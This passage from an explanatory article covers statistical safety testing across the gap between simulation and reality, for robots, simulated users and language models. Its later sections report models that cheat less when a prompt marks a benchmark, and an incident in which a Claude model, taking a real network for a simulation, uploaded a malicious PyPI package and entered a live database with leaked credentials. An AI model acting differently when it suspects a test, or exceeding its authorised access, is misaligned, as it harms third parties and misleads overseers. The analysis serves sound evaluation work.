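P(fall) = P(tilt reaches 20°) × P(tilt then reaches 30°) × P(robot then falls)

If each of the three probabilities is 10%, the robot falls in one run out of 1,000. In 300 ordinary runs, the chance of seeing no falls would be 74%. But if the tester does 100 runs for each stage, about ten should reach the next stage each time. Comparing simulation with reality at each stage also shows where the simulator is wrong, for example if it gets the first tilts right but makes recovery too easy.

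The later stages have to start from the states where earlier runs first crossed the threshold. A simulator can restore those states exactly, but on hardware someone has to reproduce the pose and speed of a tipping robot, probably with a harness to catch it. If these starts are gentler than the real crossings, the estimated risk will be too low.

### Testing against the simulator's measured error

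Another approach is to measure the simulator's error, add errors of that size to the simulation, and check whether the controller stays safe. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, tried this on a quadruped and on a wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory at Georgia Tech. Their simulator was a simple model that tracked only position and heading. The steps were:

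1. Drive the real robot to a random position, give it a random command, and measure how far its next state is from the model's prediction.
2. Repeat this N times and call the largest error Λ.
3. Add a random disturbance of up to Λ to every simulated step.
4. Run the controller in randomly chosen scenarios in this disturbed simulator, and give each run a safety score that is negative if the robot crashes.
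5. Use the lowest score to judge the controller. If 300 scenarios produce no crash, then at least 99% of such scenarios are safe, with 95% confidence.

The guarantee for Λ is calculated in the same way as one based on a series of runs without failures. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at most a fraction ε of new measurements would exceed the largest of N earlier ones. On the wheeled robot, 600 measurements gave Λ = 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of such measurements with 95% confidence. A set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this. On the quadruped, 100 measurements gave 97% coverage at the same confidence.

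The researchers then ran the chosen controllers on the hardware without further tuning. The wheeled robot avoided fixed and moving obstacles and reached its goal in all 40 tests, and the quadruped avoided fixed obstacles and reached its goal in all 10. These results alone are consistent with failure rates as high as 7.2% for the wheeled robot and 25.9% for the quadruped, so most of the evidence for safety comes from the disturbed simulator.

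That evidence is weaker than the percentages make it appear. The 99.5% applies to single steps, and if errors were independent, a 200-step run could have as little as a 37% chance of staying within Λ throughout. It also applies only to the mixture of states and commands that the researchers sampled. A controller that uses poorly modelled commands ten times as often as the sample does could exceed Λ on 5% of its steps. Comparing the controller's visited states and actions with the sampled ones would help detect this.

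The random disturbances are also a mild test because independent errors partly cancel. Over 200 steps, they typically add up to about 14 times the size of one error. A real robot that always pulls slightly to the left can stay within Λ at every step and still build up 200 times its one-step error. Searching for the most harmful sequence of disturbances would cover this case, but it might reject every useful controller, since Λ was already nearly twice the biggest movement the wheeled robot could make in one step, with metres and radians combined in one number.

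The same group had earlier proposed a limit based on complete runs. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) gives each run a robustness score, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, and uses the inequality

lowest real average ≥ lowest simulated average − largest average difference

The limit uses the lowest simulated score and the largest absolute difference between real and simulated scores across all test conditions. If the simulated robot's average clearance is at least 10 cm in every condition and the average difference is never more than 4 cm, the real average is at least 6 cm. Because the limit concerns averages, individual runs may still end in a collision. The method searches for the worst conditions with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next test. The researchers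 applied it to a Unitree A1 quadruped on several surfaces.

### When the simulator behaves randomly

A single number for the error is wasteful if the model is accurate in most states and poor in a few. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function γ(x, u) that can vary with the state x and the action u. For each part of the state, such as position or heading, the function limits the difference between a mathematical model and the average behaviour of a simulator that includes randomness:

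|average simulated next value − model's next value| ≤ γ(x, u)

They ran the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled pair of state and action, fitted γ to the results, and designed a controller that allows for errors of this size. Collecting the simulated data for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, took 8.7 hours. Their previous method assumed the simulator was deterministic, and its controller collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same position.

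The paper states guarantees of 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a pendulum. Despite the title, neither result involves real hardware. The method measures the gap between a model and a simulator, and assumes that the simulator is close to reality. It also assumes that the simulator's randomness has a known limit and that its average behaviour changes smoothly with the state. The smoothness assumption is doubtful when a foot hits the ground.

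The guarantee covers only the average trajectory. If a robot hits the left wall of a corridor in half its runs and the right wall in the other half, its average trajectory goes straight down the middle. The proof also deals with one state and action at a time, so it doesn't establish a 95.95% chance that γ is large enough along a whole run. The 1,000 runs without a collision are easier to interpret. They show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.3% for that simulator and that starting position.

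### Policies that respond to the difference

All these checks assume the policy will behave in use as it does during the test. That may be false if the policy's observations contain a *cue*, meaning anything that distinguishes simulation from reality. For example, simulated joint sensors may have no noise, and simulated camera images may have no motion blur. A network that trained without noise may react badly to it. Training can also teach a policy to rely on a cue, much as it can teach one to exploit simulator errors.

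If a cue appears in 1% of real runs and the policy behaves dangerously whenever it appears, the chance that 64 real runs all miss it is

0.99⁶⁴ = 0.53

If a dangerous cue appears in 1% of real runs, a test of 64 runs has a 53% chance of never including it, and a match then describes only the runs observed. Even if one run contains the cue, that run is only 1/64 of the data and can shift the total variation distance by at most 0.016. The tester would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once. If the cue led to danger only half the time, the tester would need 598 runs for the same chance of seeing at least one dangerous run.

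Some cues never occur in a test. A robot may behave differently when no safety operator is standing nearby, or in a building unlike the laboratory. More laboratory runs won't reveal this. The tester has to create the cue on purpose, for example by adding real sensor noise to a simulated scene, and check whether the policy's actions change. This is a strong test of a suspected cue, but it can't find cues nobody suspected.

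### Simulated users

The same problem arises for dialogue agents that developers test against a language model playing the user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 such simulators with real people. For coding and for writing tasks, they took 5,000 real conversations, gave each simulator the same goals, and used a language model to describe how the user behaved in each conversation.

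A linear classifier then separated the real descriptions from the simulated ones with 90.92% to 99.63% accuracy, depending on the simulator. The relation given earlier for the classifier test implies a total variation of at least 0.82 for the most realistic simulator and at least 0.99 for the least realistic.

The researchers also measured a noise floor by comparing real users who had similar goals with each other. They grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters and measured the difference between distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For coding, the noise floor was 0.028 and the closest simulator scored 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411.

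The result depended heavily on the choice of signals. When the researchers used the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because simulated and real conversations covered the same topics in similar words. The descriptions showed differences in manner. In coding conversations, for example, one of the best simulators was too friendly, said thank you too readily, and rarely gave the curt orders that real users give.

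An assistant that handles curt users badly could therefore do well in tests with simulated users. The study doesn't show that any assistant recognises simulated users or treats them differently. The classifier also had a description of the complete conversation, while an assistant has to respond before it ends.

### Language models that suspect a test

Some language models write about whether they are being tested. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

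That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real use. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real tasks. A tester needs to know both rates and whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

Anthropic has published some evidence on the second point, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In audits that examined the model's internal activity, investigators linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

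In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) directly measured the effect of one cue on Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. If every test contained such a sentence and real tasks didn't, a tester would expect Fable 5.2 to cheat on real tasks 7% of the time when the true rate was 34%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

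### When the model takes reality for a simulation

The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve data by breaking into a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository for Python software, and 15 outside computers installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those computers to enter a security company's live database.

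Throughout the run, the model mostly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which labelled 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the results as real for only about 1% of its actions. The results contained the information needed to tell real systems from simulated ones, but the model's earlier context strongly influenced how it interpreted them.

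Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model decided on the malicious upload, adding evidence that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

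These results make it risky to excuse harmful behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated in simulation a similar incident from the UK institute's own tests. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

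In the original incident, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for this rate is roughly 11% to 35%, so a few dozen runs were enough to show that the problem was serious.

Showing that a later model is safe is harder. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for the real world.

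### Why a mismatch can stop a deployment

Evidence of danger takes far fewer runs than evidence of safety. Suppose a simulated robot tilts beyond 20 degrees in 5% of runs, and the real one does so in 5 of its first 20. If the real rate were also 5%, the chance of seeing five or more would be about 0.3%, which is a good reason to stop. But 20 runs without a large tilt would still be consistent with a rate of 14%. If the tester checks the count after every run, the threshold for stopping should be stricter, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

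A mismatch can justify a pause even before anything dangerous happens. Suppose the case for deployment rests on 100,000 simulated runs without a collision. If the real robot spends its time in different states, those runs are evidence about a different pattern of behaviour, and the developer has to explain the mismatch or find other evidence. A match can't justify deployment, because the robot could still fail in rare cases or behave in ways the test didn't trigger.

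Some mismatches do not justify a lasting stop. The real robot may be safer than the simulated one, particularly if the simulator included strong pushes, or the difference may be in a signal unrelated to harm. The tester should check whether the real robot comes closer to its safety limits than the simulated one does. It makes sense to pause during this check, because a false alarm usually causes some delay, while a missed danger can injure someone.

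Engineers can reasonably argue that a match is evidence of safety even though no single test proves it. Suppose an engineer gives a simulator a 50% chance of being accurate near the safety limit. If an accurate simulator would pass the comparison 95% of the time and an inaccurate one 40% of the time, a pass raises that chance to 70%. Passing a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise it to 85%. The engineer could then put more trust in the simulator's estimate of rare failures, which would take too many real runs to measure directly.

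This argument depends on different tests missing different dangers. If a policy is dangerous only on wet floors and every test takes place on a dry floor, the policy is as likely to pass as a safe one. Passing ten such tests is therefore no evidence that a policy is safe on wet floors, and a single test on a wet floor would be more informative than all ten.
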